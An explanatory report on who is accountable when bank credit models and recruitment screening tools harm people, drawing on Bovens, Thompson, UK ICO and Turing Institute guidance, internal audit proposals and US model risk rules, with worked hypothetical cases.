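# Role-by-role accountability in high-stakes AI decision systems

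## What accountability means and which roles share it

Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use AI decision systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, treatment or a benefit. An AI decision system is a statistical or machine-learning model together with the data, rules, software and people that turn its output into a decision. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Many people build, run and check each system, so a person it harms often cannot tell which of them is accountable.

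In a hypothetical case, a self-employed delivery driver asks a bank for €12,000 to replace her van. The bank's credit model scores her below the cut-off, a loan officer presses "reject", and she receives a letter. She earns enough to repay the loan, but months earlier someone at the bank had merged a table of annual incomes with a table of monthly incomes and labelled all the figures annual. Self-employed applicants' incomes came from the monthly table, so the model used a twelfth of her actual income. Who should explain the error to her?

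By law, the bank should explain the decision. Under Article 18(8) of the European Union's 2023 consumer credit directive, a borrower assessed by automated processing can demand human intervention from the lender, including a clear explanation of the assessment. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). American lenders must give specific principal reasons for a refusal, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has stressed that those reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored. In May 2025 the agency withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), but the underlying regulation remained in place. "Insufficient income" would match the factor scored here but still not help the driver understand the refusal. Both sets of rules put the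 duty on the lender as a whole, and somebody inside the bank has to carry it out.

At least six people there had a part in the refusal:

- The product manager sets the system's purpose and requirements and is responsible for it until its retirement. She wanted faster decisions on small loans.
- The data wrangler obtains, cleans, joins and documents the data. He merged the tables.
- The data scientist chooses, trains and tests the model. She checked its accuracy across all applicants and never looked at the self-employed separately.
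- The domain expert knows the field in which the bank decides. Here that is a senior underwriter, who could have spotted the absurd incomes at a glance.
- The compliance officer checks the system against the law and the bank's own rules.
- The implementer is the front-line worker who uses the output to make or carry out a decision, in this case the loan officer.

Above them sits senior management, which approves the system and pays for it. The work runs through eight stages: purpose, data, model, testing, approval, use, monitoring and retirement. Real projects repeat some of these stages. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers go back from evaluation to remodelling until a model passes the threshold they have set. Job titles vary too. *Accountability in AI*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute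 for data science and AI, lists department and delivery leads, technical experts, data preparation staff, policy and domain experts, and implementers. Other British guidance gives each role duties and records.

### An actor and a forum

Much of the writing on algorithmic accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. Most organisations face several forums at once, each with its own standards. A court would ask whether refusing the driver was lawful, while a bank's auditors might care more about the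 cost of turning away good customers.

The definition excludes much of what is often called accountability. If the bank publishes a description of its credit model, that is transparency. The description may help a forum, but nobody in particular is questioning the bank. If a director orders the lending team to raise the cut-off, that is control, and the team has not explained anything to anyone. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

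People also use "accountable" as praise. *Ethics and accountability in practice*, a programme at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, separates accountability as a virtue that developers strive for from accountability as a mechanism for holding them to account, and focuses on the mechanism. The data scientist may be conscientious, but she is accountable in this second sense only if someone can make her explain why she never tested the system on the self-employed.

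*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the public sector, divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Answerability means that a specific person must explain a decision in language that someone without technical training can follow. The Institute asks for an unbroken chain of such people from the first design work to the final outcome. Auditability means that a reviewer can check how the team built and used the system. This depends on traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back through the records to the data, model version, choices and people behind it. For a loan, the trail starts at the decision record, which holds the inputs, model version, output, human action and reasons.

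A bank can easily have one part without the other. A branch manager might apologise to the driver but have no way to discover the merged tables, while an engineer might find them in ten minutes but have no duty to tell anyone.

### Cause, blame and liability

Several people caused the refusal. *Designing Responsibility*, by the political theorist Thompson (2017), sets out the usual test, under which an act or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The data wrangler's merge and the data scientist's missing check both pass that test. The loan officer may object that any colleague at his desk would have pressed the same button. Thompson rejects this excuse because if it cleared the loan officer, it would also clear each of his colleagues, and nobody would be responsible.

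People who cause harm are not always morally to blame, because ignorance or compulsion can excuse them. The loan officer saw a score and no income figure, so he can fairly plead ignorance. The product manager did not know about the tables either, but her plea is weaker. Thompson holds that ignorance does not excuse a person in charge who should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, and mismatched units are a very common data error. He is also wary of officials who say they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose the range of options, so the question is which options they really had.

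Legal liability concerns who must compensate for harm or otherwise remedy it, and the bank can be liable even if no individual deserves blame. People often confuse liability with responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Focusing only on compensation leaves a lot out, because the bank could pay the driver and leave the tables unchanged.

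A person can be accountable for a harm without having caused it or deserving blame for it. Cooper and colleagues observe that an institution may designate someone because of rank, or because that person can explain what happened. The head of lending may therefore be the right person to answer to a regulator about a merge she never heard of. However, Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, defines responsibility as contributing to an outcome and accountability as having to answer for it, and argues that the two need to stay closely aligned. Otherwise the incentives apply to people who could not have done anything differently.

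### Many hands

Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this problem first among four barriers to accountability in computing, and the 2022 paper she wrote with Cooper and colleagues revisits all four.

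Machine learning increases the number of people involved in making a system, because teams use software libraries and pre-trained models from other companies, and those components are themselves the work of many people. The supplier builds the system and provides it to others, and the deployer uses it in its own decisions. The supplier can complain that the deployer used the system for something it wasn't designed to do, and the deployer can reply that the supplier never stated the system's limits.

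Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Statistical models make that habit easier to defend, since everyone expects them to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that was 94 per cent accurate in testing, whose developers can attribute any misclassification to the expected errors. The driver's refusal could likewise be dismissed as an expected error, although a careless merge caused it. Another barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies keep the rights to a product but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

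The remaining barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. A model also cannot answer for a decision under Bovens's definition, because no forum can put it under an obligation and a fine or dismissal would have no meaning for it.

Software can produce explanations. In *HADA*, Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025) wrapped a bank's credit-scoring model in chat agents so that a business manager, a data scientist, an auditor, an ethics lead and a customer could each question its decisions. In five scripted scenarios in a test environment, users could trace how a decision was made and detect and correct a bias linked to ZIP codes. A demonstration by the tool's designers is weak evidence of how it would perform in a working bank, but a tool like this could improve auditability.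 Someone would still have to judge whether the reasons it gave justified refusing a loan, and be accountable for that judgement.

California's Assembly Bill 316, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, and may still argue that others among the many hands involved were at fault.

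Bovens describes four strategies a forum can use to decide whom to hold accountable in an organisation. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor, as when a regulator fines a bank, which avoids a search for the individuals responsible. It can start at the top, as parliaments typically do, with a minister or director who takes the blame publicly and questions subordinates internally. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation's conduct, though Bovens thinks this suits only small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. Bovens finds individual judgement the most morally defensible, but it must also be the hardest to carry out without good records.

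Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately naming no individuals and blamed such things as a "failure of imagination" instead. Readers who wanted to redesign the offices that had failed could not learn from its report which ones they were. He concedes that individual blame does not account for all of the harm, even when everyone's share is added up. He therefore proposes appointing particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and correct it, so that it is clear who should have acted if it fails again. He admits the irony that this adds to the number of people who share responsibility.

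### Before and after the event

The Turing guidance also divides accountability by time. Anticipatory accountability covers the choices a team makes before a system goes into use, and remedial accountability applies afterward. In the Alan Turing Institute's example, team members choosing a model's input features record who took part and why they chose as they did. When a rejected job applicant later asks whether the filter that screened her was biased, the implementers use those records to answer her. Leslie prioritizes anticipatory accountability and treats remedial accountability as a necessary fallback.

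This is hard to reconcile with Bovens's view that accountability is by nature retrospective. If he is right, a log that nobody reads is only preparation for accountability. But he also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, which offers a way to reconcile the two views. A meeting to approve the credit model is accountability before the event if the committee can question the data scientist and refuse to launch, but it is a formality if the committee always approves. In the driver's case, with a note of the units in each table, written at the time of the merge, the committee could have caught the error or, failing that, the bank could have explained it afterwards.

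### The RACI table and four questions

Project teams often set out who does what in a RACI table, whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. R marks whoever does the task. A marks the person who answers for the result, and by convention each row has only one. C marks people whose advice the team seeks beforehand, and I marks people who hear about it. A bank might draw up part of its table like this:

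| Task | Senior management | Product manager | Data wrangler | Data scientist | Domain expert (underwriter) | Compliance officer | Implementer (loan officer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare income data | – | A | R | C | C | I | – |
| Train and test the model | – | A | C | R | C | I | – |
| Approve it for use | A | R | – | C | C | C | I |
| Decide one application | – | I | – | – | A | – | R |
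| Monitor refusals | I | A | – | R | C | C | C |

Such a table is useful. The driver's trouble began in the first row, so the product manager must answer for it and the data wrangler can tell her what happened. But "accountable" means less here than it does for Bovens, because the table lists actors but no forum. It also omits four things that determine whether an A or an R has any effect in practice. Each raises a question that applies to hospitals and welfare offices as well as banks.

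- Authority: could this person change or stop the decision? The loan officer has an R for every application. If the bank marks him down for each override, a human decision that departs from the system's output, he has been left with the blame and little else. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, which AIhub describes as the place that absorbs liability when an automated system fails.
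- Information: did this person know enough to judge? Thompson warns that people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know. He also sees a tension between knowledge and independence, since overseers learn most from friends on the inside.
- Time: did this person have long enough to act, and did the duty outlast the project? A loan officer with ninety seconds for each file will not be reading bank statements. Staff also move on, and Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The data wrangler may have left before the first refusal letter went out.
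- Consequences: what followed for the people and organisations involved, and who had the power to bring it about? An A in a cell costs its holder nothing. The driver has a stake in this as well, because a reprimand for the product manager is of little use to her unless somebody also reopens her application.

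## British guidance that gives each role duties and records

In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The guidance covers both the tasks people are assigned, as a RACI table does, and what they should record while doing them. It starts from the principle that an organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people should be able to explain each decision to the person affected. The third part, the ICO's *What explaining AI means for your organisation*, is mainly for senior executives and covers the staff, policies and records needed to provide such explanations.

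### What each role owes, and to whom

The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* uses much the same roles as the bank in the driver's case and adds duties to explain. The product manager has the widest job. Her requirements must cover the explanations the system has to be able to provide. She also considers how the system could affect the people it will be used to assess, and makes sure it is maintained and improved.

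The development team includes the data wrangler and the data scientist. It must supply data that are representative, reliable, relevant and up to date, and it brings in the domain experts. It should favour models that people can understand, test what it builds, and support the implementers once the system is running. Before deciding, implementers weigh the system's output, and any information the tools give about which factors mattered, against other evidence. Compliance staff include the data protection officer, who advises on privacy law. They also check whether the people affected get an explanation. Senior management is responsible overall for making sure the system can be explained to the person it affects.

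Compliance staff and senior managers should both expect the product manager to assure them that the system provides adequate explanations. They usually need only a high-level understanding, but compliance staff who handle complaints need to know in more detail how the organisation reached a decision, and need training in how to explain it. In an external audit, for instance by the ICO, the organisation has to produce all its documentation and test results.

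This relies heavily on the product manager, who presumably wants her system to launch. The development team also tests its own model, and none of the listed roles is responsible for testing it again independently. The ICO's *Policies and procedures* partly makes up for this by calling for a policy owner, who monitors and enforces the rules on explanation and to whom all the other roles report. In Bovens's terms, the policy owner is a forum within the organisation.

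The data controller, the organisation that decides how and why it processes personal data, keeps the primary responsibility for having a system that can produce an explanation, even if it buys that system from a vendor. The vendor may write some of the policies, but the controller must make sure that it has done so. The ICO warns that an employer that buys an off-the-shelf product that cannot explain its outputs may need to run a second model alongside it. The employer should also make sure that the vendor trains its staff.

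A large bank can probably insist on all this, but a small charity buying the same product may have to accept whatever documents come with it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. It wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. The ICO has planned separate guidance on buying AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

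### The guidance since the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British rules on fully automated decisions, as the legal news site Mondaq (2026) explains. The ICO has not yet revised its guidance on roles to match. In July 2026 the guidance page carried a notice that it was under review because of the Act, but the text was the same as in the November 2024 version. In October the ICO still listed the guidance among the work it was building on for AI agents, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

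The rules around it are changing faster. On 31 March 2026 the ICO issued a new draft of its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations that came into force on 12 May require the ICO to write that code, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected it before the end of the year. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

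The code will have more force than the 2020 guidance, which sets out good practice but is not a statutory code, because the regulator takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. The regulator is now the Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 with the same powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

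### The governance log

The ICO's pages describe who should do what. The Alan Turing Institute's *Putting accountability into practice* adds the process-based governance framework, a template that a project team fills in. The template covers governance actions, which are any planned steps that keep the project safe, fair or explainable, such as assessing its effect on the people concerned. For each action, the team writes down the roles involved, a time frame for following up and how it will log the work. The resulting records go into a single digital file called the process log.

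An entry for a recruitment tool might look like this:

- Governance action: bias self-assessment before launch
- Named role: data scientist, with advice from the domain expert in HR
- Follow-up: repeat within three months of launch and after every retraining
- Record: invitation rates by group, with the date, the author and the model version

The follow-up date is easy to overlook but may be the most useful line in the log. A bias test from before launch gives little information about the people who apply a year later. With the date recorded, anyone who opens the log can see whether the team has missed it. The team still has to decide who reads the log and what happens after a missed date.

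Teams draw up the framework while planning the project. They ask whether the roles form a continuous chain of human accountability, how to repair any gap, and how each person will come to understand their role. They also answer two questions about components and data from outside suppliers. They return to all these questions each time they repeat their assessment of the effects on people, so the log should change as the project does. The Institute accepts that low-stakes projects need less of this, but it still wants basic records from every project because a team's first estimate of the risk may be wrong.

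A version of The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) for a government department calls for records that are contemporaneous and attributable, meaning that people write them at the time and put their names to them. A note explaining a choice is worth much more if its author wrote it before anyone complained.

### A recruitment tool, role by role

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook based on the guidance, includes a fictional case for workshops. A company receives hundreds of applications for each vacancy and wants a model to select people to interview. It has more than 6,000 applications from the past five years, but the data may be inconsistent because the application process changed during that time. The workbook lists 15 possible features, including years of experience, skills, degree subject, university, salary preference,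 gender, race, ethnicity and whether a member of staff referred the applicant. The team can choose anything from a linear regression, which is fairly easy to explain, to a neural network, which is harder to explain.

According to the workbook, the AI system decides and an automated email informs the applicant. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and extra safeguards apply if the decision also has legal or similarly significant effects. But the workbook's team list includes an HR implementer, for cases with a human in the loop, and a hiring manager who can personalise the email. The team therefore has to decide whether anyone looks at an application before the rejection goes out.

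The workbook leaves all such choices to its readers. One plausible set follows, with the record each choice would create and a question an applicant or auditor might later ask.

| Role | Choice | Record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management | Approves the tool for analyst jobs only, for one year | Signed approval with its conditions and end date | Who let this go live, and for what? |
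| Product manager | Requires a person to confirm every rejection | Requirements document | Was anyone supposed to look at my application? |
| Domain expert in HR | Drops staff referrals and the name of the university | Feature list with a reason beside each of the 15 | Why did the model count this and ignore that? |
| Data wrangler | Excludes applications on the oldest form | Data factsheet with sources, cleaning steps and exclusions | Whose applications did the model learn from? |
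| Data scientist | Picks a simple points model and invites anyone who scores 60 or more | Numbered model version, test results by group, reason for the threshold | Why 60? |
| Compliance officer | Keeps gender, race and ethnicity out of the model and allows them only in bias tests | Data protection impact assessment | Did the model use my ethnicity? |
| HR implementer | Confirms or overrides each rejection | Decision record | Who looked, and what did they see? |
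| Hiring manager | Sends the explanation and offers a review | Copy of the email with a reference number and time stamp | What did you tell me, and whom can I ask? |

The compliance officer's answer is only partly reassuring, because a model without an ethnicity column can still pick up ethnicity from other features. Leslie and Briggs therefore tell designers to watch for hidden proxies, and the data scientist's test results by group have to cover them.

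### Reconstructing one rejection

Suppose the company rejects an applicant for an analyst post, and she replies that she has nine years' experience and asks what went wrong. The reviewers open the record of the decision.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Data snapshot | CV and application form as they arrived on 3 March |
| Feature values | Experience: 2 years. Matching skills: 4. Relevant degree: yes. Matching terms in written answers: 4 |
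| Model version | Points model 2.3, with CV-reading software 1.8 |
| Score and threshold | 53, against 60 for an invitation |
| Reviewer | HR officer, opened 16:42:10, confirmed 16:42:21. Screen showed the score and feature values |
| Reason | "Insufficient experience" |

They begin by repeating the calculation. Version 2.3 gives 3 points for each year of experience up to ten, 6 for each matching skill, 15 for a relevant degree and 2 for each matching term. Her score should therefore be 6 + 24 + 15 + 8 = 53, which matches the record, so the model worked as designed.

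Next they compare the feature values with the snapshot. Her CV shows nine years of work, but she had laid it out in two columns and the software read only one. So "insufficient experience" accurately described the calculation, even though it was false about her. With the right figure she scores 27 + 24 + 15 + 8 = 74 and gets an interview.

The record also shows that the HR officer spent eleven seconds on the file and never saw the CV, so he could not have caught the mistake. The product manager is accountable for the screen that left out the CV, and the development team for not testing the software on different layouts. If the record had held only the score and the reason, nobody could have worked this out.

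Leslie and Briggs suggest that the people carrying out such a review include someone who implemented the original decision. That person knows the case but would also be judging the eleven seconds they spent on it, so it seems wise to have somebody else lead. Leslie and Briggs also want applicants to learn in advance how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider.

### Lineage, versions and tamper-evident logs

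The reviewers could trace the "2" to the CV reader because the company had kept the data's lineage, a record of where each value came from and what happened to it on the way. The company can also use lineage to list every other applicant whose CV passed through version 1.8 of the reader, pick out the two-column CVs and reopen those cases, even if the applicants never complained.

Version control keeps each saved version of the code, data and model under its own identifier. The ICO's *Documentation* asks organisations to track each model update and what changed, so that they can explain why one version reached a decision that an earlier or later one might not have. If the company had overwritten version 2.3 in April, the reviewers would have had to guess at the calculation. *Documentation* also asks for records of every stage from the first decision to use AI, including the specifications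 the organisation rejected. It says a system that recommends films needs far less documentation than one used in recruitment.

These records are of little use if somebody can quietly edit them after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by means of a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given string. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

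- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)

Suppose entry 1 is the HR officer's confirmation and he later changes the eleven seconds to eleven minutes. Hash 1 then changes and no longer matches the copy inside entry 2. He could update entry 2 to match, but that changes hash 2, so he would have to rebuild every later entry.

Someone with full access to the log could do that, or delete its most recent entries. The company therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone it does not control, such as an external auditor, who can compare it with the log later. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since that hash was sent. It would not reveal that the officer had entered a false reason in the first place.

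Chained logs also make it harder to comply with data protection rules, since the company must eventually delete old CVs. One solution is to store the CVs elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log, so that deleting a CV leaves the chain intact. The EU AI Act imposes its own logging duties but does not require this technique.

### How many decisions to check

The analyst complained, but most rejected applicants don't, so somebody should also check decisions that nobody has questioned. The number to check depends on how common errors are. If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all right is 0.95ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error needs this probability to be below 0.05. It is 0.051 for 58 decisions and 0.0485 for 59, so she must sample 59.

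If only 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the same reasoning gives 299 files. The calculation assumes a large pool of decisions, and a small pool requires fewer files. In the workbook, the company decides roughly 6,000 applications in five years, or about 100 a month. If five of those 100 decisions are wrong, 45 files are enough.

It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she misses half of them, she needs 119 files instead of 59. If she sees only what the HR officer saw, she will miss the analyst's case however many files she opens. The score, the feature values and the reason all agree with one another, so she has to go back to the CVs to find the error.

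Errors that fall mainly on one group are harder to find. If a tenth of applicants have two-column CVs, a random sample of 59 will contain about six of them. If the error rate within that group is 5 per cent, the chance of catching an error is only about 26 per cent, so the reviewer needs 59 files from that group alone. Finding no errors in 59 files suggests that the error rate is probably below 5 per cent, which at this company could still mean nearly 60 wrong decisions a year.

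This kind of sampling checks the process but cannot replace the person who confirms each rejection. The ICO says in *Recruitment rewired*, its March 2026 report on automated hiring, that employers who include meaningful human involvement must apply it consistently to every candidate within a hiring stage.

### An internal audit before launch

In the British scheme, the project team keeps most of the records about itself. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that other employees of the same company audit a system in five stages before it launches. The proposal borrows from industries with a longer history of safety checks, such as aerospace and medical devices.

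| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors compare the intended use with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use case, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors work out who is involved in the product and interview them | Stakeholder map, interview transcripts |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the developers' own documents | Audit checklist, datasheets describing the data, model cards describing the model's uses and performance |
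| Testing | Auditors try to make the product fail and rank the risks | Results of adversarial tests, ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Auditors and developers weigh the results and agree what to fix | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

The work includes a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which people list the ways a product could go wrong and rate how likely and serious each one is. For the recruitment tool, that list would ideally include "CV reader misses part of the page". The auditors could then present the same career history in ten CV layouts and check whether all ten get the same score. This test would have caught the analyst's problem in an afternoon.

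Raji and colleagues try the framework on an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a mistake could be disastrous. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that photograph customers when they smile. The contrast is meant to show that even a trivial-looking product raises questions, since a smile detector may work better on some faces than on others. They provide sample documents only for the photo booth, without experimental results or a summary report. The exercise therefore shows that people can fill in the forms, but it does not show whether the audit would find a serious fault in a real product or whether managers would act on it.

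In the audit, people who did not build the system look for its faults before the company decides whether to launch. The Turing log is more useful after launch, because its follow-up dates continue through the life of the system. A company could sensibly use both. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. But internal auditors also get access to code, data and staff that an outsider would struggle to obtain.

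### Complete files and a harmful system

An organisation can complete every one of these documents, with an accurate factsheet, genuine test results and a properly signed approval, and still harm people. To train a model on the 6,000 past applications, the data scientist needs a label for each, and the obvious one is whether HR invited the applicant to an interview. If HR staff passed over people with career breaks for five years, many of them mothers, the model will learn to do the same and reject good applicants. It will still score well in testing because the test data contain the same pattern. The company never finds out how the people it turned away would have performed.

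Some of the documents could expose this. Leslie and Briggs suggest showing that different groups receive similar outcomes, and comparing invitation rates for men and women would reveal the gap. But many of their checklist items only require the team to describe how it did something, such as assessing the quality of its data. A team could write that description even if its data were bad. Internal auditors have a better chance of noticing the problem early, because before testing starts they carry out a social impact assessment of who could suffer. The audit can also fail if they record the problem and management launches the system anyway.

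A company can easily list an HR implementer in its table of roles, and include his confirmation in every decision record, without anyone having given an application real thought. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The finding is tentative because the employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, but employers who volunteer to talk to their regulator are unlikely to be the least compliant.

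Detailed role descriptions can even create gaps. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes a similar proposal in its *Role-Level Accountability Contract*, under which each person answers for the system's outcomes within their own role. It lists reduced flexibility as one drawback, because employees may feel confined to their roles and find it hard to contribute beyond them. For example, the HR officer might notice that many experienced people seem to have only two years' experience, but not raise it because they consider CVs the data wrangler's responsibility.

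Records are still useful despite this objection, but it does affect which ones are worth demanding. Without a decision record, the analyst's complaint would have ended at "insufficient experience", and the other applicants with two-column CVs would never have heard from the company again. Any team can write "Bias assessed, no concerns" about any system. It is much harder to conceal bias when the entry sets a minimum invitation rate for women relative to men before the test, gives the measured rate afterwards and names the manager who must suspend the tool if the rate falls short. Mondaq reports that the ICO expects employers to test automated recruitment regularly and review it for bias every month. These checks would produce entries with that detail, provided that somebody sets the minimum in advance.

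## American banks: separating those who build a model from those who check it

No role in the British guidance has to test a model independently of the people who built it. American bank regulators had made that a separate job nine years earlier. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

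Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its version of the 2011 text, counts a model's input data and output reports as parts of the model, along with the calculation. If the delivery driver had applied to an American bank, the merged income table would also have been subject to validation.

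### Who owned, controlled and checked a model

The regulators divided the work into ownership, controls and compliance. The business unit that used a model owned it and was accountable for its performance. Risk-control staff set limits on its use and managed the independent review. Compliance meant that both groups had to follow the bank's own policies on models.

| Role | Duties under the 2011 guidance | Records |
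|---|---|---|
| Developer | States the model's purpose, justifies the data and method, tests the model | Documents that someone new to the model can follow |
| Business unit (model owner) | Makes sure that staff build and use the model properly and that it has been through validation | Notice of new or changed models, information for validators |
| Validator | Looks for errors and limitations, challenges developers and users | Validation report |
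| Risk-control staff | Manage validation, monitor limits, restrict a model's use if necessary | Plan for corrective action |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the whole arrangement works, without repeating the validation | Findings for the board |
| Senior management | Assigns competent staff, makes sure that challenge happens, fixes problems promptly | Regular reports to the board |
| Board of directors | Has ultimate responsibility, keeps model risk within the bank's tolerance | Policies that it or its delegates approve and review every year |

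In the driver's bank, the product manager would be the model owner and the data scientist would be a developer, but nobody does the validator's job. The guidance also provides the forum that a RACI table lacks. Under it, a validator can make the data scientist justify her tests, and risk-control staff can stop the product manager from using the model.

The regulators tried to keep these roles apart. Internal auditors who had validated models could not assess the overall framework. A bank could hire outside validators, but someone on its staff had to be able to understand and evaluate their results. The same principles applied to purchased models. If the vendor withheld the code, the bank had to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. Hospitals that buy medical models face the same difficulty.

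### Effective challenge

The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence, and they saw independence as a way to get the incentives right. A validator should generally be someone who did not build the model, does not use it and has no stake in whether it passes.

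Suppose the driver's bank had employed a validator. If her bonus had depended on the number of loans, she would have had little reason to check the income tables closely. If she had known statistics but not lending, she might have accepted that a full-time courier lives on €3,000 a year. And if she had spotted the problem and written a memo, the head of lending could have ignored it. The guidance therefore gave validators explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and called for them to report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. A bank that found significant deficiencies was not supposed to use the model until it had resolved them, except under very tight constraints.

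The regulators suggested testing validators' influence by looking for cases in which a validation led the bank to change a model or its use. If a bank's validators have passed 200 models without prompting any change, they are probably weak.

Users can also challenge a model, and the regulators welcomed this but did not rely on it. People rarely question a result that benefits them, and they may assume a model is sound because the bank benefits from it.

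### The model inventory

Validators can only check models they know about. The guidance therefore called for an inventory of all models a bank was using, was developing or had recently retired, with someone in charge of the list for the whole firm. An entry gave the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and their sources, and the date of its last update. It also named the people responsible for developing and validating the model, and listed past and planned validation dates. Internal audit checked that the inventory was accurate and complete.

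After the driver's complaint, an inventory like this would have shown whether the bank's credit card and overdraft models used the same income table.

### Validating a loan model

Validation under the 2011 guidance had three elements: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

The validator assesses conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense. She reviews the developers' evidence for their choice of data, variables and method, compares it with alternatives and runs her own tests. In a sensitivity analysis, she changes an input slightly and measures how much the output changes. In a stress test, she tries extreme values. She also checks whether the data represent the bank's customers. If the table shows a median income of €31,000 for employees and €2,800 for the self-employed, she should find the driver's problem before the model goes live.

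Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank starts using the model. It includes process verification, which means checking that the inputs are still accurate, the code works as designed and only approved people can change it. The regulators warned that spreadsheets and similar tools are "particularly prone to model risk". Monitoring also includes benchmarking, in which the validator compares the model's results with those of another model or with outside data, such as a credit bureau's. If the results differ, the error may be in the benchmark rather than the model. Two models that use the same bad table can also agree and both be wrong.

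Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. In back-testing, the validator makes this comparison using data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the model forecasts that 3 per cent of 2,000 borrowers, or 60 people, will default within a year. If borrowers default independently of one another, the actual number should usually fall between about 45 and 75. If 95 default, the bank should look for the cause.

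Like the recruiting company, the bank has no outcomes for the people it turned away, so back-testing cannot directly detect a refusal like the driver's. It might still provide a clue, because any self-employed applicants who were approved even though the model counted only a twelfth of their real income must have been very well off, and would probably repay much more reliably than the model predicted. If the model forecast 12 defaults among 200 of them and there were only 2, the forecast was badly wrong, but a manager who worries only about losses would see the result as good news.

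### What overrides reveal about a model

The 2011 guidance treated an override as a sign that the model was not working as intended or had limitations. Frequent overrides, which a bank might see as a discipline problem among its loan officers, often meant that the model needed revision or redevelopment. So did overrides that consistently improved the results.

A loan officer may have information the model lacks, such as the applicant's bank statements. One officer who disagrees with the model may simply be generous, but when many officers disagree with it about the same kind of applicant and turn out to be right, the problem is more likely to lie in the model.

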